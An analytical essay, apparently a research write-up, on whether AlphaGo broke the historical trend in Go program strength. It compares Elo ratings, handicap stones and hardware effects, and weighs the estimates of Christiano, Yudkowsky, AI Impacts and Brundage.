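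The association changed its hardware at the same time. Some programs moved from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1. Either change could explain the jump. In her 2013 report, Grace tried to separate the two by checking two other chess rating lists that had not changed their hardware. These also jumped, so the new program was much stronger. But the Swedish list rose further than the other two, and the difference was roughly the 120 points that its average program gained that year. Grace concluded that the hardware and the program had each produced a large jump.

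AlphaGo presents the same difficulty, because it used far more processors as well as new methods. Go had no independent list that kept the hardware constant, and DeepMind did not release AlphaGo for others to test. Most of the evidence on how much the hardware mattered therefore comes from DeepMind's own experiments.

The Swedish list may also make progress in chess look smoother than it was. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM had designed for chess, so it could not appear on a list of programs for standard computers. A Go list with the same rules would have left out the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The chess record is good evidence that ordinary programs improved steadily, but weaker evidence of what a large company could do with a special project.

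The other comparison is AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used a convolutional neural network, the same type that AlphaGo later used. AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet competition in 2012 and mislabelled 16.4% of the images. In the previous two years, every team had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress using the error rate, four using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. The researchers preferred the last two measures because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

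AlexNet was therefore below the ten-year threshold on all three measures. However, the competition had run only twice before, so the "past rate" is just the improvement between 2010 and 2011. If that improvement had been half as large, the same result in 2012 would have been about 7 to 13 years early. Go has a much longer record, so its average rate depends less on any one year.

### The missing study of Go

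AI Impacts never finished a study of Go, although an early version of its list of suggested projects, quoted by Sempere, described recent Go AI as a "particularly important" possible discontinuity to check. The proposed measure was the Elo rating that programs could achieve, adjusted for hardware.

Go is not among the 21 completed case studies, nor in the copy on AI Impacts' wiki, last updated in March 2021. By that month the suggestion was also gone from AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018), which still listed two related projects, one on how long machines take to cross the range of human ability and one on how much of the progress in a single area of AI comes from hardware. The researchers kept a separate list of partly investigated cases, and had around fifty suggestions that they had not looked into or had not finished. They do not seem to have published a Go study since.

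The omission leaves a gap in AI Impacts' wider argument, though it is not evidence that AlphaGo was on trend. AI Impacts argues that large jumps are rare in technology and that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect one in AI. Its researchers wrote that they would think jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The strength of Go programs was such a measure. They had heard a similar claim about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several games with one method, but had not investigated it.

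There is no full study, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made an informal estimate in 2021 in a conversation he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky. Grace's 2020 page on Go gives the dates when programs reached certain human levels, but does not give the size of any discontinuity in years.

### Other things people mean by the word

Sometimes a trend speeds up and stays faster for years. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the previous trend, and the average yearly gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. The printing press cut the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. The search method UCT had a similar effect on Go programs, which improved faster for several years after 2006. A lasting increase in the rate of progress can matter more than a single jump because the extra progress keeps adding up, but each step may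 be too small to count as a discontinuity.

Others judge discontinuity by how quickly machines go from worse than people to better. Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from a human beginner's level to beyond the best players, and AI Impacts (2020) gives about 50 years for chess. By this measure, Go programs overtook people gradually.

The range can also be much narrower. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the dangers of AI, covers only professionals. According to the essay, Go programs took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

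This passage started a dispute on the forum where the essay appeared. One contributor suggested that Go programs had gone "instantly" from being too weak to train against to being far better training opponents than any human. Another replied that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that people did train against it. The second contributor also thought Lee Sedol could probably have beaten the version that played Fan Hui, noting that Lee still won a game against AlphaGo five months later.

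Much of this disagreement comes from which range of ranks people measure. There are 38 steps from 30 kyu to 9 dan amateur, each worth about a stone, but the professional range covers only 2⅔ stones on computer-go.info's scale. Programs improving by one stone a year would have crossed it in less than three years without any jump. AlphaGo was faster than that, but because the range is so narrow, crossing it quickly is much weaker evidence of a discontinuity than it sounds.

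A third complication is that the public sees only what a laboratory chooses to show. DeepMind announced AlphaGo more than three months after the program had beaten Fan Hui, and most people then compared it with Zen and Crazy Stone. DeepMind's own researchers may have seen gradual improvement over a series of prototypes. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the question, asks how many designs DeepMind tried and how strong its second-best attempt was. If DeepMind discarded many designs, the improvement from one to the next was probably more gradual. Finding out would require ratings for the prototypes from before October 2015.

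The same page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AlphaGo shows that AI can advance in jumps. He argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little new technology compared with earlier systems. On this view, a program's results can jump even when the techniques behind it develop gradually.

### An invented example

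Suppose programs for some game were at 0 points, the level of a human beginner, in 1990 and gained 10 points a year after that. The weakest professionals were at 300 points and the champion at 350. In 2010 a laboratory started improving the best public program, and kept the results secret until 2014.

| Year | Best public program | Laboratory's program |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 200 | 200 |
| 2011 | 210 | 250 |
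| 2012 | 220 | 300 |
| 2013 | 230 | 350 |
| 2014 | 400 | 400 |
| 2015 | 410 | 410 |

The public record has a 16-year discontinuity in 2014, because programs made 17 years of progress in that one year. The slope did not change lastingly, since programs gained the usual 10 points in 2015. Programs took 24 years to go from beginner to better than the champion, but they passed the entire professional range in the last year.

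There was no ten-year discontinuity inside the laboratory. The first gain of 50 points came four years early, and the second came slightly less than four years early because the average rate had risen. From the third gain on, AI Impacts' researchers would probably treat 50 points a year as the new trend. The public saw the laboratory's four years of faster progress as one jump.

If the laboratory had published its program every year, the public would have seen the same gradual rise, and the record would not have shown a 16-year discontinuity. But programs would still have reached 400 points in 2014, 16 years ahead of the old trend, which would have reached that level in 2030.

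## How many years ahead of trend AlphaGo was

By DeepMind's ratings, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was two to six years ahead of the old trend, the one that beat Lee Sedol was four to eight, and AlphaGo Zero was nine to fourteen. The ranges are wide because they cover different assumptions about how many Elo points a year earlier programs had been gaining and whether to date the last of them to 2012 or 2015. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero is the least reliable because its rating comes from games against other versions of AlphaGo.

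### Where the ratings come from

DeepMind ran one tournament for each of its two papers in *Nature*.

| Program | Elo rating | Paper | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 2016 | games against other programs and reduced versions of AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Fan on one machine | 2,890 | 2016 | 494 wins in 495 games against other programs, plus handicap games |
| AlphaGo Fan on many machines | 3,140 | 2016 | 77% against the one-machine version, plus ten games against Fan Hui |
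| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 2017 | games between versions, plus five against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 2017 | games between versions |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 2017 | games between versions |

In the first tournament, every program had about five seconds a move. Silver and colleagues calculated the ratings with BayesElo, a program that looks for the ratings that best fit all the results at once. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, while the other programs each ran on one.

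Games without a handicap are little help in measuring the gap between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, because a program that wins every game could be 800 points ahead or 2,000. DeepMind's researchers therefore also gave Crazy Stone a four-stone start and rated that version as a separate player, at 2,526. AlphaGo on one machine still won 77% of those games. By the Elo formula, 77% is a lead of 210 points, but the published ratings differ by 364. A version of AlphaGo without the value network won 53% against the same opponent, although it was rated 110 points below that opponent. No single set of ratings can fit all these results, so an error of 100 or 200 points in AlphaGo Fan's rating, or up to about a year of progress at the old rate, would not be surprising.

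For the second tournament, Silver and colleagues kept the earlier ratings for AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone and two other old programs, and again allowed five seconds a move. AlphaGo Fan's rating in this paper is 3,144 points, which is too close to the earlier figure to matter. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put Lee at about 3,500. If Lee had won one more game, the lead would have been only 70 points.

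DeepMind (2017) showed Crazy Stone and all the versions of AlphaGo in one bar chart when it announced AlphaGo Zero. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog article about DeepMind's game programs, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

### The gap in years

Crazy Stone had the highest rating of the older programs, so the calculation starts from there:

years ahead = (AlphaGo's rating − 1,929) / past yearly gain − years since the baseline

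If Go programs gained one stone a year and a stone is worth 230 points, they gained 230 points a year. Christiano uses 200 points a year. AlphaGo Lee was 1,810 points above Crazy Stone, which is 7.9 years of progress at 230 points a year. Counting from 2012, that progress took four years, so AlphaGo Lee was 3.9 years ahead of trend.

| Version | Points above Crazy Stone | From 2012, 200 a year | From 2012, 230 a year | From 2015, 200 a year | From 2015, 230 a year |
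|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 1,211 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 1,810 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3,256 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 14.3 | 12.2 |

Three of the twelve results are above ten years, the threshold AI Impacts uses for recording a discontinuity, and all three are for AlphaGo Zero. Its result falls short of the threshold only when calculated with both the 2012 baseline and the faster past rate.

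Moving the baseline from 2012 to 2015 changes every result by three years. The rating of 1,929 belongs to the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, according to the table of programs in Silver and colleagues' paper. Using it for 2012 assumes that the best programs were already that strong. The KGS ranks roughly support this, since Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012 and Crazy Stone's best rank was still 6 dan when DeepMind tested it. But programs may have improved in those three years without rising in rank. At a trend of 200 points a year, the results from 2012 are about a year too low if programs gained 200 points. If they gained 600, the results are three years too low, and correcting them would give the same answer as the 2015 baseline.

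The three-year difference therefore comes from the slowdown after 2012. Programs fell behind the trend line drawn in 2012, so AlphaGo had to make up that lost progress before it could get ahead of the line. The 2012 baseline is right for asking whether AlphaGo arrived earlier than a forecast made in 2012 would have predicted, while the 2015 baseline is better for asking how far AlphaGo was above the programs that existed at the time.

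The number of years depends just as much on the past rate of progress. Go programs gained an average of about 0.7 stones a year from 1991 to 2016, or 161 points a year at 230 points a stone. At that rate, AlphaGo Lee was 10.2 years ahead from the 2015 baseline, just above the threshold, and AlphaGo Fan was 7.5 years ahead.

AlphaGo Zero's lead also built up over two years and four versions, while a discontinuity is meant to be a single advance. Measured from the 2015 baseline, with a trend of 200 points a year, AlphaGo Fan contributed 6.1 years of the total, AlphaGo Lee 2.6, Master 4.8 and Zero 0.9. None of these steps is close to ten years. The lead looks like a 14-year discontinuity if we compare 2015 directly with the end of 2017, but not if we record each version as it appeared.

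### Ratings from games between related programs

Games between successive versions of a program can exaggerate its gains, because a new version can learn to exploit habits of the old one. Suppose each of ten new versions beats the one before it in 75% of their games. Each step is worth about 190 Elo points, so the last version is rated about 1,900 points above the original. If half of each gain came from exploiting the previous version's habits, the last version would be only about 950 points stronger than the original against outside opponents, and games within the series would not show the difference.

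AlphaGo may have had a habit of this kind. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match by steering AlphaGo into a complicated fight that it misread. A contributor to the forum thread *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* suggested that a newer version might have learned to set the same trap reliably, which would let it give the old version a large handicap without being much stronger against people. The contributor thought it equally possible that the newer version was much better.

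The problem is easier to see in Leela Zero, a public program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan wrote that its rating from games against itself had reached 16,000 by April 2020, on a scale where random play is 0. In the same discussion, moha replied that this rating could keep rising long after the program had stopped improving.

DeepMind's researchers reduced the bias by adding the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but there were only 15 of these, and they involved only the first two versions. Silver and colleagues list no human games for Master in their calculation, though it had won 60 in a row online. A player with a lead of about 510 points wins 95% of the time and would win 60 in a row in about one attempt in 22, so Master was very probably at least 500 points stronger than its opponents. If they were about as good as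 Lee Sedol, that supports a rating of at least 4,000. The published figure of 4,858 could still be right, since winning every game sets no upper limit on the rating, but the evidence for the last 850 points comes from games between programs.

The table's results for AlphaGo Zero stay above ten years if this inflation is small enough. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's. If 18% of that difference is inflation, the result of 11.3 years falls below ten. The result of 12.2 years falls below ten if 35% is inflation, and the result of 14.3 years does if 60% is. The results for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee depend much less on games between AlphaGo versions.

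Research on KataGo, a later public program that plays far above human level, exposed a more basic limit of Elo ratings. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and eventually won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. The programs won by luring KataGo into blunders that a person would notice, not by playing Go well, and one of the earlier ones lost to amateurs. By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate means a lead of about 600 points, so a rating based only on those games would place the attacker far above every professional.

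An Elo rating measures how a player does against the opponents it has met, and a program with a very high rating can still be helpless against a particular trick. Earlier programs had this weakness too, as Gailly showed when he beat HandTalk while giving it 17 stones, so it doesn't mean AlphaGo's lead over them wasn't real. But it is a reason to treat a gap of several thousand points as a record of ordinary games rather than a precise measure of skill.

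### Christiano's estimates

Christiano raised his estimate of how far ahead of trend AlphaGo was from roughly zero to ten years during an argument with Yudkowsky on the morning of 21 September 2021. They were discussing whether AI progress is usually gradual, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump AlphaGo had made. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published the exchange.

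He began with the date when a program first beat the best human. Programs had gained about a stone a year and had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. He read DeepMind's chart as placing AlphaGo Fan 4 to 5 stones higher about four years later, and attributed one of those stones to more computing power during the game. That leaves 3 to 4 stones in four years, which is no faster than the trend. He argued that AlphaGo Fan was within one or two stones of the best humans, and that still more computing power could close that gap fairly predictably. He concluded that beating the best human was not a big discontinuity.

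Christiano then said that this understated the jump, because AlphaGo Fan was a prototype still improving fast. The final system had gained about 8 more stones, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He subtracted about 3 stones for computing power and arrived at six years. He suspected that DeepMind's rating method made the margin look too large, so he settled on about five years.

Two and a half hours later he repeated the calculation in Elo points. The final system was about 3,200 points above the old one, or 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. Five years had passed, so it was 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine. He later added to the same message that his best guess was ten years, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also said that he had understated how much of the gap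 came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

No new data appeared between these estimates. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was 14.2 stones above Crazy Stone at 230 points per stone, while Christiano's first figures add up to 12 or 13, so rounding had lowered his estimate by one or two years. Replacing 230 points a year with 200 added another two years. He also deducted less for hardware the second time. He gave no calculation for the final step to ten years, though ten is close to the 11 years he had before any deductions.

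In Christiano and colleagues' transcript, Christiano calls the final system "AlphaZero", but the chart he cites is for AlphaGo Zero. He also dates the old program to 2012, although DeepMind had tested a 2015 version. With a 2015 baseline, his method gives an estimate of 14 years ahead of trend before deductions and 10 to 12 years after them. His 2012 date is still defensible if the aim is to compare AlphaGo with a forecast from that year.

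His first conclusion was that beating the best human was almost on schedule, but his later method contradicts this. Even measured from the 2012 baseline, AlphaGo Lee was about five years ahead of a trend of 200 points a year, and it had already covered more than half of the distance from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero. Hardware accounts for some of those five years, but it would have to account for nearly all of them to put AlphaGo Lee back on trend.

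### Stones or Elo points

Yudkowsky objected to measuring strength in stones before Christiano switched to Elo. He asked what the record of chess programs would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He thought that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could always search for a different one that made progress look predictable. He considered going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years a huge leap. He also doubted that the programs had really been 5 dan, since they might have earned that rank under narrow conditions such as fast games.

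Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the number that separates two neighbouring ranks among amateur dan players. As for hindsight, the graph of past progress was from 2014. (Grace's report, which he had linked, is from 2013, but both dates are before AlphaGo.)

His second answer is convincing. The first is weaker, because Grace's trend is in ranks, and converting it to Elo points requires knowing how many points a rank was worth when programs were much worse.

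A rank appears to span fewer Elo points at lower levels. gennan calculated from the European Go Federation's historical results that a rank spans about 50 points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. DeepMind's handicap games follow the same pattern. A four-stone handicap was worth 458 points to Pachi, the weakest of the three programs, 525 to Zen and 597 to Crazy Stone, the strongest.

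Gaining one rank a year meant gaining far fewer Elo points a year when programs were kyu players. DeepMind's tournament included GnuGo, an older program that does not use Monte Carlo tree search. GnuGo was rated 431 and ranked 5 kyu on KGS, ten ranks below Crazy Stone, and the gap between their ratings averages 150 points a rank. If programs gained one rank a year, they gained 150 points a year at that average, rather than 230. AlphaGo Lee would then be 11 years ahead of trend from the 2015 baseline, and AlphaGo Fan eight.

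The other consistent approach is to measure AlphaGo in handicap stones as well. David Silver gave the necessary figures at a forum in Wuzhen in May 2017, during the match with Ke Jie. According to Okun, who reported on the event, AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. At one stone a year, this gives:

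| Version | Stones above Zen and Crazy Stone | Years ahead from 2012 | Years ahead from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 10 | 5 | 8 |

None of these estimates reaches ten years, mainly because a stone is worth more Elo points at the top. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, pookpooi divided the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master by three stones and got about 366 points per stone, compared with 230 on KGS. Silver gave no handicap figure for the later AlphaGo Zero. It was 327 points above Master, so at 366 points per stone it would be less than one stone stronger, and its lead from 2015 would be about nine years.

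Yudkowsky was right that the unit matters, since it decides whether AlphaGo passes the ten-year mark. He was also right to be surprised by Christiano's figure of 8 stones. He had said he would not be shocked if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones, which would leave little room for a gain that large. By Silver's figures, Master was 6 handicap stones above AlphaGo Fan, fewer than Christiano's Elo-based count would suggest.

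Silver warned, however, that handicaps between programs do not necessarily convert to handicaps between people. Professionals at the forum suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead. A version that starts with three extra stones may therefore give much of the advantage back, in which case three stones overstates the gap. A handicap can also understate the gap. A contributor to *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* recalled that Leela Zero crushed the professional Haylee in an even game and again when it gave her two stones, but played absurd moves and lost easily when it gave her three.

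The gap between 5 dan amateur and 9 dan professional is four stones on computer-go.info's scale, or four years of progress. On DeepMind's scale, the gap between Crazy Stone and Lee Sedol was roughly 1,570 points, or seven to eight years of progress at Christiano's and DeepMind's rates. Yudkowsky had some reason to doubt the 5 dan rank, because Zen earned its best ranks in fast games and was about a stone weaker in slow ones. Starting one stone lower would put AlphaGo another year ahead of trend in a calculation that uses KGS ranks, but it would not change the Elo table, which uses DeepMind's own games.

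The stone-based results are the better guide to whether AlphaGo broke the trend Grace recorded, because they measure past progress and AlphaGo's jump in about the same unit. They are also less precise, because one stone corresponds to a year of progress and Silver reported only whole stones.

### The claim of a decade

Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced the result. He wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade, and said that the same observation appeared in the paper.

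Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo's defeat of a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". This describes what people expected. Their paper does not fit a trend to the strength of earlier programs or extrapolate one. Experts can expect slower progress than the record suggests, so a result can surprise them while being close to the trend.

The paper's three references for this belief also differ widely in age. Two are surveys from 2000 and 2002, by Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, and the third is a 2014 article in *Wired*. A prediction in 2002 that a win was at least ten years away would have been correct, since the win came in 2015. AlphaGo could look nearly a decade early only when compared with the prediction in the *Wired* article.

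At least one forecast of about a decade did refer to the trend. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about ten years at that rate. Programs starting at 6 dan would need that long only if each professional grade were as wide as an amateur one. With professional grades a third of a stone wide, the same rate would close the gap in three or four years.

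Yudkowsky was writing about AlphaGo Fan, the only version then known outside DeepMind, which, by the Elo table, was two to six years ahead of trend. Even from the 2015 baseline, it would have been ten years ahead only if past progress had averaged 121 Elo points a year or less. Progress was slower than that from 1997 to 2008 and from 2012 to 2015. But 121 points a year is well below one stone a year, converted to Elo at DeepMind's rate, and choosing it means treating a slow period as the trend.

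ARK Invest, an investment firm, reached a similar figure by charting how often chess and Go programs would lose to professionals. It concluded that AlphaGo had improved more than a hundredfold in one year, equal to ten years of progress with earlier methods. A hundredfold change in the odds is 800 Elo points, so ARK's conclusion implies that earlier programs gained only about 80 points a year. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, the same improvement would equal four years of progress. ARK and Christiano disagree mainly about how fast programs had been improving before AlphaGo.

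Yudkowsky's later argument, in the passage that Issawiki quotes, requires only a break in the trend, not a jump of a full decade. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, says that AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs but doesn't give a number of years. The ratings support a clear break. AlphaGo Fan was five or six years ahead of the programs of 2015, more than the four-year jump that AI Impacts found in chess, but it ran on far more hardware than other Go programs.

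## How much of the gap came from computing power

AlphaGo Fan was 1,211 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone, but it also ran on a far larger system. AlphaGo Fan used 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics chips (GPUs), which are much faster at running neural networks. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs. About 250 points of AlphaGo's strength came from running on many machines instead of one. An older program might have gained 500 to 700 points from the same number of CPUs, if it had kept improving at the rate earlier tests found on smaller systems. That gain would still leave about half of the gap.

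These figures are for playing compute, the computation a program uses to choose moves during a game. DeepMind also used a great deal of compute to train the networks. The effect of that training is harder to express in Elo points, because the older programs did so little training that there is nothing to compare it with.

### AlphaGo on different machines

DeepMind's researchers measured how computing power during play affected the program's strength by running the same program and networks on different hardware. Each version had two seconds a move. The last column shows the gain in rating over the row above for each doubling of the number of GPUs.

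| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Points per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 42 |

The versions with up to eight GPUs ran on one machine, and the others ran on many. The version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. Going from eight GPUs to 176 is about 4½ doublings and added 250 Elo points, or 56 points per doubling. At 230 points a stone, that is a gain of just over one stone. In direct games, the 176-GPU version beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 210 points, with an uncertainty range of about 150 to 260.

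The one stone that AlphaGo gained from running on multiple machines was a small part of its lead over other programs, but it mattered a lot against Fan Hui. His rating was 2,908, so AlphaGo would have been about even with him on one machine.

The gains from single steps up in hardware are too erratic to mean much. The 64-GPU version won just 52% of its games against the best single-machine version, which had 8 GPUs. This is probably because the 64-GPU version had only 12 search threads, each running one simulation at a time, while the single machine had 40. Some pairs of versions also played few games. The 112-GPU version won 64% of its games against the 176-GPU version, despite an overall rating 61 points lower.

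The very large gain from the second GPU seems to have come from removing a bottleneck. AlphaGo normally gave two of its eight GPUs to the policy network and six to the value network. With only one GPU, the two networks had to share it. The program could add positions to its search tree only as fast as the policy network could process them.

Silver and colleagues also varied the number of search threads on the eight-GPU machine. AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,203 with one thread to 2,867 with 32, an average of 133 points per doubling. The first doubling added 190 points and the last added 89. Extra search therefore had diminishing returns, as researchers had already found in older programs.

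### What older programs gained from hardware

Grace's 2013 report collected two measurements of how much Go programs improve with more computing power. In the first, Pachi's programmers changed the number of simulations it ran per move and rated each version against another program. The second, from 2008, did the same with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and a much weaker one called FatMan. In both, each doubling of simulations added around 100 Elo points, though later doublings added less. With a 100-point advantage, a program would win about 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the computing power. Pachi gained less when it ran on a cluster of separate machines, which have to pass results to one another over a network.

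The 2008 test also shows how much computation better code could save. To start the two programs at about the same strength, the testers gave MoGo 64 simulations a move and FatMan 1,024, or 16 times as many. That is four doublings, or roughly 400 points.

At 100 points per doubling, moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to AlphaGo's 1,202 would add

100 × log₂(1,202 / 32) ≈ 520 points

and bring its rating to about 2,450. That would still be 690 points below AlphaGo Fan. Zen started with only eight CPUs, so it had more doublings available. The same calculation gives it 720 points and a rating of about 2,610, which leaves a gap of 530.

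Both estimates are probably too high, since they ignore that gains shrink as computing power grows and that connecting many machines adds overhead. AlphaGo gained only 56 points per doubling of computing power on its cluster. At that rate, Crazy Stone would gain about 290 points. The programmers would also have had to adapt both rival programs to run on the cluster, because DeepMind had already given each one the best hardware it supported.

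The estimates leave out AlphaGo's 176 GPUs, which Crazy Stone could not use. If its programmers had found a way to run simulations on them, and each GPU had done the work of 100 CPUs, Crazy Stone would have gained about 920 points and still been nearly 300 points behind AlphaGo. Closing the whole gap at 100 points per doubling would have taken about 141,000 CPUs.

MoGo's record also suggests that processors alone were not enough. In 2008, it ran on a supercomputer with more cores than AlphaGo had CPUs, and it still needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional.

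The table shows how far ahead of trend AlphaGo Fan remains after subtracting the effect of hardware. The two ends of each range are based on past gains of 200 and 230 points a year.

| Points deducted for hardware | Gap left | Years ahead from 2012 | Years ahead from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,211 | 2.3 to 3.1 | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| 250 (AlphaGo's own gain) | 961 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| 520 (Crazy Stone at 100 per doubling) | 691 | 0.0 to 0.5 | 3.0 to 3.5 |

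The old trend already includes ordinary hardware growth, which Grace thought accounted for about half of all progress in Go programs. Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs were normal for 2015, so the deduction covers only the hardware AlphaGo had beyond those 32 CPUs.

With the largest deduction for computing power, AlphaGo Fan arrived almost exactly when a 2012 forecast would have predicted, but it was still at least three years ahead of the programs that existed in 2015. The same deduction would leave AlphaGo Lee 1,290 points above Crazy Stone, or 5.6 to 6.5 years of progress at the old rate. One year had passed since 2015, so AlphaGo Lee was 4.6 to 5.5 years ahead of trend, though it ran on a different kind of hardware.

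### Brundage's case for equal resources

Shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage, who studies progress in AI, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much better a program's methods are. He proposed tracking several "states of the art" at once. Crazy Stone represented what a small team could do with little computing power, while AlphaGo's cluster showed what a large team could do with an enormous amount, so comparing the two directly mixes the effect of better methods with that of greater resources.

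Brundage's main evidence was DeepMind's scaling test. With one GPU, AlphaGo was rated only 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about one stone. He thought this version might have been no stronger than Zen19X, which had just reached 7 dan. He also looked for other Go programs running on large systems and found none with more than about 36 CPUs. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

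The one-GPU version is a poor basis for that conclusion. Adding a second GPU raised the lead over Crazy Stone from 252 points to 809, although a machine with two GPUs is not very different from a machine with one. The versions in the scaling test also played only one another, which can inflate the differences between them, so the one-GPU version may have been more than 252 points above Crazy Stone.

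The time limits add more uncertainty, because Crazy Stone's rating came from games at five seconds a move and the scaling test allowed two. DeepMind's researchers assigned the eight-GPU version of AlphaGo a rating of 2,890 at both time limits, although it must have been somewhat weaker with less time. The table is therefore better for comparing versions of AlphaGo with each other than with Crazy Stone.

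Brundage thought the fairest comparison would be with darkforest, Facebook's program, since it also used neural networks and GPUs. Facebook had taken it offline after DeepMind's announcement, so nobody could run the two on the same hardware. But the details he gave suggest that hardware was not the main explanation. Darkforest's largest version used 64 GPUs and reached 5 dan on KGS, while AlphaGo used eight GPUs on a single machine and was 961 rating points above Crazy Stone, a 6 dan program. Darkforest had only eight CPUs, so the systems were not equal, but having many GPUs was clearly not enough to reach AlphaGo's strength.

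He also suspected that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to its training on human games. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without human games, so they were not essential to the method. But DeepMind used far more training compute for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaGo Fan might have done badly without them. AlphaGo also had 15 to 20 people working on it, many more than other Go programs had.

The same data also suggested to Brundage that human players occupy a narrow band of possible skill, since hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. The same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one step if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, and would probably have fallen short on the computers of 10 or 20 years earlier. On this view, the timing of a breakthrough depends partly on when someone decides to spend the money, and a sudden advance can result from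 years of steady hardware growth that nobody had yet used.

He then extended the line through DeepMind's ratings to about five minutes a move and got a rating of roughly 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's level. Going from two seconds to five minutes is about seven doublings, so his estimate assumes a gain of around 46 points per doubling. The match could not test the prediction, because DeepMind had also improved the program. With both versions given five seconds a move, AlphaGo Lee's rating was about 600 points above AlphaGo Fan's, which means that much of the improvement did not depend on longer thinking.

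The same problem came up with Atari games, where programs had at least reported results at different levels of computing power. In early 2017 Brundage predicted that the best program's median score across the games would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year, where 100% is a professional games tester's score. Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best program with resources similar to those of 2016 reached 223%. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), he counted the prediction as correct but warned that it made progress look faster than it had been. Marc Bellemare, an expert he consulted, said that such comparisons partly measure how many resources researchers have.

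### Stronger programs on smaller machines

Later versions of AlphaGo needed less hardware to play than earlier ones, which suggests that its strength did not depend mainly on hardware. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists the chips each version used, including TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
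| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

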